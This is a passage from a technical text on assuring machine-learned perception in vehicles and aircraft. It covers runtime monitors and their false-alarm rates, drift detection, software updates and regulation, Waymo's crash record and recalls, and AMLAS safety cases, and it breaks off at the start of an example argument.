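Dario and colleagues tested all three types of monitor together on a small network that finds the runway in images of a landing approach. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five others for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 more runways, each showing one runway. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew a box whose overlap with the true box (the shared area divided by the combined area) was less than 70%.

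The monitors worked in series:

- The ODD monitor checked the six ranges for position and attitude.
- The OOD monitor measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image, and rejected values at the extremes of the training data.
- The model-scope monitor used the values in the network's last layer before the output. The researchers had grouped these values for correct detections in the training images and drawn the smallest box around each group. In operation, the monitor rejected a detection that fell outside every box.

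They used three metrics, each a share of all test images. Safety gain is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor rejected, residual hazard is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor accepted, and availability cost is the share that the model got right and the monitor rejected. The last column below can be calculated from the other three.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
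|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD + model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD + model scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also needlessly rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. That sum is weak evidence, since the gains from monitors that rejected images at random would add up in much the same way.

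The ODD and OOD monitors were hardly better than rejecting images at random. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the images and gave a safety gain of 4.6%. Rejecting that many at random would have given 4.1%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The OOD monitor gave a gain of 4.1%, compared with 3.9% for random rejection. Only the model-scope monitor clearly beat random rejection, with a gain of 4.0% compared with 2.1%. An operator may still need the ODD monitor, because nobody has justified using the network outside its ODD, but in this test the boundary of the ODD did not match where the network starts to fail.

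A second experiment degraded the test images with brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. The OOD monitor did much better here. With the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images and the OOD monitor rejected every image, whereas the model-scope monitor caught errors in only 4.7%. But the OOD monitor rejected almost every image with the weakest noise too, even though the network was still right on 68% of them. It also missed most errors caused by medium frosted blur, which left a residual hazard of 32.7%.

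Dario and colleagues accept many needless rejections of spoiled images because such images should be rare. They say that needless rejections of ordinary images would make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

### Why most alarms are false

Failures are rare, so even a monitor that looks accurate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the pedestrian detector fails on one frame in 10,000, and the monitor flags 95% of the bad frames and 5% of the good ones. In a million frames:

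| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad frames | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 good frames | 49,995 | 949,905 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about 0.2%. At 30 frames a second, the monitor raises 1.5 false alarms a second. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one good frame in 10,500, and it would still raise ten false alarms an hour.

Whether to act on an alarm depends on the consequences of acting. With 526 false alarms for each real one, braking hard at every alarm makes sense only if braking for the real one prevents more than 526 times the harm of a needless stop. A warning light does less damage, but drivers would soon ignore one that flashed 1.5 times a second. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, recommends evaluating the monitor and the intervention together. An alarm is useful only if it comes while the intervention can still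 work and if acting is the better choice, given how common failures are and how bad each outcome is. The study's results come from simulation, where all 262 failures were robots running out of time, so they provide little evidence about collisions.

### Combining frames

A monitor can raise fewer false alarms by waiting for several flagged frames before it acts. If it acts only when at least eight of the last ten frames are flagged, and its errors are independent, it detects 98.8% of failures that last for ten frames, and false alarms fall to less than one in 5,000 hours.

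The errors are unlikely to be independent. If low sun causes the monitor to flag every frame during 1% of driving, the eight-out-of-ten rule doesn't help, and the car spends 36 seconds of every hour in a false alarm. The rule also delays the response, and the car travels 4.6 metres in ten frames.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) combines evidence over time to limit the probability of a false alarm across a whole episode, as long as the safety condition that the monitor checks is valid. This limit is more useful than a per-frame rate, because a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per frame has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a single second.

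Other monitors look for inconsistencies between frames, such as a pedestrian who suddenly disappears. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes several. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested one on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. It required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the safety requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of them.

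This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers defined failure by the same requirement that the monitor checks. In one of the 29 cases, the confidence score dipped for three frames but the detector never lost the pedestrian. In the two cases that the monitor missed, the detector had classified a person as something else, such as a statue, so the rule for pedestrians didn't apply. The rule also wouldn't apply to a person whom the detector never reports.

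The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. Yang and Wang calculate with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6%, and they call this strong evidence. It is weak evidence for a monitor that triggers emergency braking, because a 3.6% rate would mean a needless stop in about one ordinary scenario out of 28.

### NASA's runway centreline system

Researchers at NASA have combined a monitor with a fallback for a drone that taxis down a runway. A network estimates from camera images how far the drone is from the centreline and how far its nose points away from it, and a simple controller steers. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), studied it in a flight simulator. Following an aviation standard, ASTM F3269, they treat the network's output as unassured and add three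 parts:

- a monitor, made of conventional software that developers certify separately;
- a switch that decides which component steers the drone;
- an assured fallback that takes over, with some restrictions, when the network fails the checks.

The design also includes a second network that performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt on the lens. The switch selects this network when the monitor detects dirt in certain parts of the image.

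The monitor checks about 30 rules. For example, the network's outputs must not freeze or jump around, and the drone must not spend more than ten seconds near the right edge while pointing further right. Another rule stops the switch from going back and forth too often. An earlier paper, *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022), shows how a monitor can ignore brief errors. Its monitor tolerates a heading outside ±10 degrees for up to two seconds, and a suggested rule allows at most three such lapses in 20 seconds. The paper's fallbacks range from dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and direction, to stopping and contacting a remote operator.

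Tolerating brief errors can be dangerous. At its speed limit of 5 metres a second, the drone moves 8.7 metres sideways in ten seconds if its heading is off by 10 degrees. If it started four metres from the centreline, it would pass the researchers' safety limit of 40 feet (12 metres) before the ten-second rule triggered an alarm.

The rules can also allow more than the evidence supports. The network was trained only on 9 a.m. images, and the aircraft's shadow on the runway made it less accurate in the afternoon. The 2022 paper reports satisfactory performance only until about 1 p.m., and the 2024 paper reports a drop after 2 p.m., yet the rule allows operation until 2:30 p.m.

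A more basic weakness is that the rule about the runway's edge uses the network's own estimates of position and heading, so it never triggers if the network wrongly reports that the drone is on the centreline. The monitor also receives satellite navigation data, but its rules use them only to check the starting position and the speed. Comparing the network's position estimates with the satellite data throughout the run would provide a more independent check. Neither paper reports how many failures the monitor catches or how many false alarms it raises, so the system is a useful example of the architecture but not yet evidence that it works.

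### When stopping is not safe

Unlike a taxiing drone, an aircraft on its landing approach can't stop if a monitor rejects the runway detector's output. It needs another source of guidance or has to climb away and try again. The three monitors in the runway experiment rejected 41% of images, so a fallback triggered by every rejected image would be useless.

Yang and Wang distinguish three responses. A fail-safe system moves to a state of minimal risk, such as a controlled stop. A fail-operational system switches to a backup that can carry on, preferably a simple one that doesn't use AI. A fail-degraded system continues with less capability, for example at a lower speed and a greater distance from the car ahead. The fallback in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) is fail-degraded, since the car slows down and keeps following its lane. This avoids stopping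 in fast traffic, but the car still has to detect the lane. If spray on the lens has stopped both the pedestrian detector and the lane detector from working, the fallback fails for the same reason as the component it replaces.

The invented car always has a driver, so switching off automatic braking and warning the driver is a reasonable fallback if the driver has time to respond. A driverless car would need a backup that works without the camera.

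### Assuring the monitor

Monitors can also be faulty. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists incomplete coverage, outdated information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts. Developers can verify a rule-based monitor like other software, but they still have to show that its rules are the right ones. A learned monitor is as hard to trace to requirements as the detector, and its training data may have the same gaps.

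A monitor may not reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 1,000 encounters and the monitor catches 95% of those in time. Together they miss 1 in 20,000, which is the carmaker's limit. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of the detector's misses, the carmaker needs about 60 misses, and the monitor must catch all of them. Finding that many takes about 60,000 recorded encounters, the same number needed to test a detector directly against the limit.

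Engineers can save time by causing failures on purpose, for instance by covering part of the lens on a test track, but the results then apply only to those kinds of failure. They also need to test the detector, monitor and fallback together. *Physical AI* recommends this because a shared fault in sensing or timing can defeat several safeguards at once.

A learned monitor that is too unreliable to control the brakes can still help engineers find the detector's failures, because a false alarm then gives them one more frame to check instead of triggering an emergency stop. With the false-alarm figures above, they would have to check about 527 flagged frames to find one real failure, which takes nine hours at a minute a frame. Searching at random would take 10,000 frames and 167 hours.

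## Drift, updates and renewed approval

A runtime monitor checks one frame or a few in a row. The carmaker also needs to know whether the streets have changed since it trained and tested the detector, because its evidence comes from the streets as they were then.

Drift is a change over time in the inputs a component receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. For example, drift has occurred if one in 300 pedestrians encountered across a fleet of cars starts riding a new kind of scooter, even if no single frame looks alarming. A single person crossing the road in a dinosaur costume is instead an unusual input that the car must handle immediately.

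Even a monitor that raises mostly false alarms can reveal drift. If it normally flags 5% of frames, chance would typically move that share by only about 0.07 percentage points in a sample of 100,000 frames from separate journeys. A rise to 5.5% would therefore show that something had changed, but it would not identify the cause.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

Let x be an input and y its correct output. The probability of meeting the two together is

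P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

where P(x) is how often the input occurs and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is to be correct for that input. Either factor can change.

If the input distribution P(x) changes, the detector may do worse overall even if its miss rate in each condition stays the same. Suppose it misses pedestrians in 0.1% of daylight frames and 1% of night frames. If the share of night driving rises from 10% to 30%, the overall miss rate rises from 0.19% to 0.37%.

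A change in P(y | x), often called concept drift, means the same input now has a different correct answer. This is rare for a pedestrian detector, unless the carmaker changes its definition of a pedestrian. It is more common in medicine. For example, a new treatment may make patients with certain test results less likely to deteriorate, so a model that predicts deterioration from those results will overestimate their risk.

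*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand, recommends continuously checking a model's inputs and outputs against a baseline from training. These checks can miss pure concept drift, in which the correct outputs change but the inputs stay the same. A model with fixed weights then keeps producing the same outputs, and only new labels can show that they are now wrong.

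### Detecting drift when labels come late

Labels often come late. When a learned component marks a suspected tumour, a biopsy may confirm it within weeks, but a tumour the component misses may go unnoticed until the next screening, perhaps years later. Data from cars has no labels until somebody pays an annotator to add them.

Engineers can start by comparing properties of unlabelled data from different periods, such as frame brightness or the height of detected people. They should compare January with the previous January, because comparing it with July will show seasonal drift every year. They should look at each city separately, since a large shift in one small city barely changes the fleet's average.

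Proxy indicators are closer to the hazard. The carmaker could count how often the radar reports an object that the camera misses, how often a detected pedestrian vanishes for a few frames, or how often drivers brake hard before the system does. Such a count becomes a safety indicator when the carmaker sets a limit for it and decides in advance what to do if the count exceeds that limit. The detector's average confidence is a weaker proxy, because a network can assign high confidence to wrong detections.

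Labelling a random sample measures errors directly, but only common ones. Suppose the detector normally misses people in 10% of frames. Labelling about 1,850 independent frames that contain a pedestrian takes 31 hours and gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. Missed encounters are much rarer. If the detector normally misses 1 in 50,000 encounters and the rate rises tenfold, a sample of 3,000 labelled encounters would probably contain no misses.

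Incident reports come from outside the car, so they can reveal faults that the carmaker's own data do not. In October 2025, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after one media report of a driverless Waymo taxi passing a stopped school bus. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before. Cameras on the local school buses filmed passing vehicles, so the school district could count incidents without relying on what Waymo's software had recognised. But the number of reports also depends on publicity and policing, so it can rise or fall even when the cars' behaviour hasn't changed.

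### When every difference is significant

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to compare two samples of one quantity, such as brightness. For each level of brightness, engineers calculate the share of frames at or below that level in each sample. The test uses the largest gap between the two shares, D. With n observations in one sample and m in the other, it reports a difference at the 5% level if

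D > 1.36 × √((n + m) ÷ (n × m))

| Observations in each sample | Smallest gap the test reports |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.0061 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 |

With a million observations on each side, a gap of about 0.002 is enough. To see how little this can matter, suppose the detector misses 1 in 100,000 encounters by day and 1 in 25,000 at night, and 30% of encounters happen at night. Its overall miss rate is

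0.7 × 0.00001 + 0.3 × 0.00004 = 0.000019

or about 1 in 53,000. If the share of night encounters rises to 30.2%, the test can report drift, but the miss rate has risen by only a three-hundredth of its value. Even if all encounters happened at night, the detector would still meet its limit of 1 in 20,000.

Suppose that riders of a new type of scooter make up 0.3% of encounters and the detector misses 1 in 100 of them. These misses add 0.00003 to the overall miss rate and bring it to 0.000049, just below the limit of 0.00005. But the detector would exceed the separate limit for scooter riders, however few of them there were.

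A change of a few tenths of a percentage point is therefore harmless for night driving but serious for scooters. The carmaker has to set a separate threshold for each quantity, based on how much of the safety margin a change uses up. For scooter riders, it might investigate at 0.1% of encounters, which would use about a third of the margin. The carmaker then needs the statistical test only to check whether the change is real.

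The test also assumes that the observations are independent. If a million video frames carry only as much information as 3,700 independent ones, gaps of up to 0.03 can easily arise by chance, and the formula will indicate drift that isn't there. Testing many quantities adds more false alarms. A team that tests 50 unrelated quantities a day at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms daily.

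### One update from trigger to rollback

In the invented fleet, the share of encounters involving scooter riders exceeds 0.1%, which triggers an update. Engineers search the recordings for scooters, label several thousand encounters, and add those from the training streets to a new release of the dataset. They retrain the network, and version 4.1 becomes version 4.2.

Next come regression tests, which check whether the update has broken anything that used to work. The engineers run both versions on the same collection of deliberately difficult encounters:

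| Group | Encounters | Missed by 4.1 | Missed by 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scooter riders | 2,000 | 60 | 8 |
| Adults on foot, day | 20,000 | 10 | 9 |
| Adults on foot, night | 10,000 | 20 | 19 |
| Wheelchair users | 1,000 | 3 | 11 |
| All | 33,000 | 93 | 47 |

The total has halved, but version 4.2 misses the same three wheelchair users as before and eight more. If the two versions were equally good with this group, all eight changes would go in the same direction less than 1% of the time. The engineers should therefore not release version 4.2 yet. They could add wheelchair users to the training data and test again, preferably with some new encounters so that the test stays independent.

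Once a new version passes, the carmaker can run it in the background in customers' cars while the old version still controls the brakes. This provides 10,000 hours of comparison a day across the fleet without adding risk. Engineers review the frames where the versions disagree, so the comparison doesn't reveal a person whom both versions miss.

A staged release then lets the new version drive a few cars at a time. If the new version has a fault that appears on average once in 10,000 hours, a hundred cars driving an hour a day have a 7% chance of encountering it in a week. A thousand cars driving the same hours have a 75% chance in two weeks. Small stages are therefore likely to catch only frequent faults, and the carmaker should not treat a first week without faults as evidence of safety.

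It should also decide beforehand which results will cause a rollback to the old version. Rollback is quick if the car keeps a copy, but it brings back the fault that led to the update. The old version may also be incompatible with newer maps or cameras.

Another option is to restrict where the system operates until a fix is ready. After Waymo's cars drove into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall. All affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April 2026, while the final remedy was still being developed. The restriction was not enough, and in May Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

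### UN rules on vehicle software updates

UN Regulation No. 156 governs vehicle software updates in the countries that apply it, which include EU members and Japan but not the United States. A manufacturer needs a software update management system, a set of procedures that an authority audits and certifies for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles concerned, check that the software is compatible with them, and record whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval (an authority's acceptance of the design). If it does, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one.

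For wireless updates, the vehicle must have enough power to finish the installation. If the installation fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must return to its previous software or enter a safe state. The manufacturer also has to tell the user what the update changes.

These rules deal well with broken installations and lost records, but they offer less protection against an update that installs correctly and leaves the network detecting fewer wheelchair users. The restoration rule doesn't apply in that case, and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether the retrained network affects the approval.

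### Which old evidence survives retraining

Retraining can change every weight in the network, but some of the evidence for version 4.1 does not depend on the weights.

| Evidence for version 4.1 | Use for version 4.2 |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and system requirements | Valid if the detector's task and operating conditions are the same |
| Audits of frames and labels | Valid for the frames that haven't changed |
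| Test encounters | Reusable, but engineers must run them again |
| Robustness proofs | Invalid until a verifier repeats them |
| Checks that the car's computer runs the network correctly | Mostly valid if only the weights differ |
| Monitors that use the detector's internal features | Invalid until engineers refit them |
| Months of driving without a failure | Direct evidence about version 4.1 only |

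The last row is the most controversial. On the strictest view, version 4.2 is a new component with no driving record. This fits the FAA's emphasis on evaluating the component that flies. Another view is that the evidence partly reflects the process, so if a team has produced ten good versions, some confidence in the eleventh is justified. EASA's learning assurance lends this view some support, because it also relies on a disciplined process.

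A calculation shows how much a driving record can carry over. After a year without a failure (3.65 million hours), the invented carmaker can claim with 95% confidence that version 4.1 fails less than once in 1.2 million hours. Suppose that one update in 100 introduces a fault that appears every 10,000 hours. That possibility alone gives version 4.2 an expected failure rate of

0.01 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000 per hour

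which is higher than the limit just established for version 4.1. The old record is therefore worth much less than the carmaker's record of making updates safely. New driving would soon help, because three days of failure-free driving by the whole fleet would cut the chance of such a fault from 1% to about 0.05%. But those three days would expose every customer to the risk.

The strict view is right about performance. Repeating automated tests and proofs takes little work compared with collecting the data, so there's little excuse for relying on old results. The process view gives a reasonable starting estimate of how likely an update is to go wrong, provided the carmaker counts its bad updates as carefully as its good ones.

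### Models that learn in service

Everything so far assumes that the weights stay fixed between releases. The FAA calls AI with fixed weights learned AI and distinguishes it from learning AI, which keeps adapting while it operates. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, the FAA's roadmap assigns additional oversight to learning AI, including runtime monitoring and continued safety evaluation.

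If each car trained its own detector, the detectors could adapt to new scooters within days. But the fleet would soon contain 10,000 different networks, and no test laboratory would have examined any of them in its current state. Engineers could no longer pool evidence from different cars, and one car driving an hour a day for a year without a failure supports only the claim that its failure rate is below about 1 per 120 hours. A car that learned from its own detections would also reinforce its own mistakes.

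The usual compromise is for the carmaker to train the network centrally on the fleet's recordings and release the same fixed version to every car. Engineers can also let the system adapt within limits they have tested in advance, such as correcting the camera's brightness by up to 20%. Both approaches are slower or narrower than unrestricted learning, but the carmaker always knows which network it must show to be safe.

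### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have developed a way to approve some updates before they exist. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration. A predetermined change control plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
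- an assessment of their effects.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each. The guidance covers the agency's three main routes to market, known as 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that it also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance itself creates no legally enforceable duties.

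Suppose the maker of a skin-cancer detector plans to retrain it for new cameras. The plan might require the new version to find at least 95% of cancers in a fixed set of test images, with results falling by no more than two percentage points for any skin tone. The plan would cover retraining for another camera, but not using the detector on children if the FDA had cleared it only for adults.

The plan must also specify which earlier version each new version is compared with. If each version may be two points worse than the one before, five updates could lose ten points without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original prevents this.

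These plans suit changes that a manufacturer can predict, such as a new camera. They are less useful for unforeseen drift, because the manufacturer can't specify tests for it in advance.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the largest body of field data on driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, per million miles:

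| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injuries, it also assumes that 32% of human crashes go unreported. Without that assumption, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The serious-injury result implies that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes, where average drivers would have had 58. Because three is such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo may also have undercounted these crashes, since it marks a case as "unknown" when it can't obtain the police report in time.

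The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, has checked part of this record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports, then judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

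The results for San Francisco differ more. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and 84% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo's adjustment for location may also contribute to the gap. The size of the benefit in a particular city is therefore less certain than the overall finding of fewer crashes.

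Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, in cities with little snow. It doesn't include a separate result for deaths because the company considers its mileage too small for one. That mileage is close to the 275 million fatality-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their calculation assumes one unchanging system, and Waymo used many software versions.

Waymo pools data across versions to gain statistical power and evaluates each new release separately before deployment. Pooling is sensible for estimating the service's overall effect so far, but it can hide a bad update. At the average rate, a release driven two million miles a week for eight weeks would be involved in about 11 injury crashes. A release that was 50% more dangerous would be involved in about 16, but chance could easily explain the difference. Both numbers would also be far below the 60 expected for human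 drivers over the same distance.

Outside researchers can't make even this comparison for other companies, because those companies have to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS concludes that the federal reporting system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets grow.

### The school bus recall

An August 2025 update to Waymo's software introduced a fault of a kind that crash rates can miss. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which gives Waymo's account, the update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After stopping for a school bus, the updated software sometimes treated its own car as an obstruction and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo does not specify in the report whether the changed prediction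 method was a learned component.

Waymo rolled out the release across its fleet in mid-September. Field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, and engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause in October. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

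The staged rollout of the August release evidently did not stop the fault from reaching the whole fleet. The case also shows why old evidence is hard to carry over. Earlier test results for the priority-vehicle feature depended on the predictions it received, though they might have seemed safe to keep because the feature itself had not changed.

The fix did not end the violations. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car.

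At least one of them had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo taxi stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A regression test of only the corrected software could have succeeded while the complete system, including the assistant, still failed.

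Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging but hard to weigh without knowing how many stopped school buses its cars met. If they met 30,000 and passed none illegally, the violation rate would be below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but if they met only 300, it could be as high as 1 in 100. Citations also undercount violations, because the police don't see every one.

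### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's freeway recall followed a similar course. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and began updating them on 16 June. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

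On 5 November, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into another construction zone in California. The next day, one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

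The November incidents came more than four months after the return to freeways. That period was a weaker test than its length suggests, because cars with the same software meet the same roadworks and so these failures come in clusters. Of the 16 construction-zone entries described for April, May and November, 15 happened on three days. The strength of the evidence depends on how many different construction sites the updated cars had passed safely, which cannot be determined from a count of miles or months without incidents.

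## Combining the evidence in a safety case

The invented carmaker now has test results, label audits, a monitor and a driving record, but none of them shows on its own that the detector is safe enough. The detector can pass its tests and still miss people in dark clothes if the annotators overlooked them, and even perfect labels don't help if the recordings come from the wrong streets. A safety case sets out how these pieces of evidence depend on one another. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and to address a particular use of the system in particular surroundings.

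### Drawing the argument

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of boxes and arrows. In the examples below, the hazard is that the hypothetical car brakes hard when nobody is ahead.

| Element | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim to support | The car brakes needlessly less than once in a million hours. |
| Context | Information that fixes what the claim means | The operational design domain (ODD); a definition of needless braking |
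| Assumption | A statement that the argument relies on without proving | The logs record every braking command. |
| Strategy | The way smaller claims add up to a larger one | Argue separately about the detector and the braking software. |
| Justification | The reason for choosing that strategy | The hazard analysis found no other cause. |
| Solution | A piece of evidence | Three million hours of driving without a needless stop |

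One kind of arrow means "supported by" and another means "in context of". Engineers divide goals into smaller ones until a piece of evidence can support each one directly, and they mark any goal they haven't finished.

A complete GSN diagram can still have a false conclusion. *CoDefeater* (2024), a study of using language models to find weaknesses in safety arguments, points out that smaller claims typically support the claim above them without guaranteeing it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) adds that GSN offers little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough, and that engineers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

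### AMLAS and the stop sign

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case while developing a learned component. In each of its six stages, the team produces documents and uses them to fill in a ready-made GSN pattern. The completed patterns together form the component's safety case. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that finds stop signs for a self-driving car.

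Scoping produces the safety requirements on the component. The team considers how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles, how many it will meet, and how many frames of each sign the camera will record. In the example, the network must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and have less than a 1% chance per frame of reporting a sign that isn't there. At 30 frames a second, that last limit would still allow a false report about every three seconds, so later software has to filter them out. Paterson and colleagues list the factors behind these figures but don't show the calculation.

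The requirements stage turns these limits into measures that suit a trained model. The example uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes. The network must score at least 0.90 throughout stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, damage and obstruction. The team must also show that meeting the new measure satisfies the original limits. A score of 0.90 isn't enough, because a network that found 90% of the signs, with perfect boxes and no false detections, would reach 0.90 and still break the 95% limit.

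Data management produces requirements on the data, three separate datasets (for development, internal testing and verification), and a log of how the team made them. In the example, the signs must be ones found on British roads, but the images come from Germany, so the team removes the signs that Britain doesn't use. The remaining images still differ from British ones because German signs usually stand on the right of the road rather than the left. The data must also include every viable combination of the listed conditions. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations before the team excludes impossible ones. Paterson and colleagues describe only one gap, a shortage of heavy rain, which the team fills with synthetic images. Adding these images doesn't show that the data include heavy rain combined with, for example, a damaged sign in the dark.

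Model learning produces the network, its internal test results and a log of design decisions. The team starts from a network trained for a self-driving truck, trains many candidates, and picks one with a good balance between missed signs and false detections.

To verify the chosen network, the team tests it on data not used in development, including deliberately hard cases such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. The team also uses a tool called DeepCert to find the density of artificial fog at which the network stops meeting its requirement. If the artificial fog is realistic and is denser at that point than any fog the car should normally meet, the team can argue that the network is robust to fog.

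Deployment produces test results for the finished system and a log of assumptions about the hardware and surroundings. The car's computer runs a lighter version of the software that stores the weights less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer. The team also plans how to monitor the assumptions once the car is in service.

### Reports from AMLAS projects

Paterson and colleagues describe applications of AMLAS in three industries. In healthcare, a team used it for the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The hardest part was defining the scope and requirements. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments would be unsafe and how the model's advice could lead to them.

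Another healthcare project shows why the process has to continue after deployment. The designers of a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis, now in clinical trials and clinical use, had missed a hazard. The system could correctly classify tissue as cancerous but mark too little of it on the map shown to the doctor. The team had to reassess its original hazard analysis.

The aerospace application is a wildfire alert system. Its safety case covers all six stages and centres on two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. The main automotive example is SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system.

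These reports show that different teams can follow the method, but not that it made their products safer. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it with case studies, which will provide only qualitative insights. They also leave open how to define precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements on safety grounds. Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS for relying on manual work with little tool support.

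### An argument for the pedestrian detector

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby set out a stricter way to write safety cases. They want the reasoning to be mostly deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if everything below it is true. Chen and colleagues list the five kinds of step the method allows. Each can have a side claim stating what must hold for the step to be valid.

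Suppose that the carmaker has added wheelchair users to the training data and now wants to release version 4.3 of the detector. A short argument might look like this:

| Kind of step | Step in the argument | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
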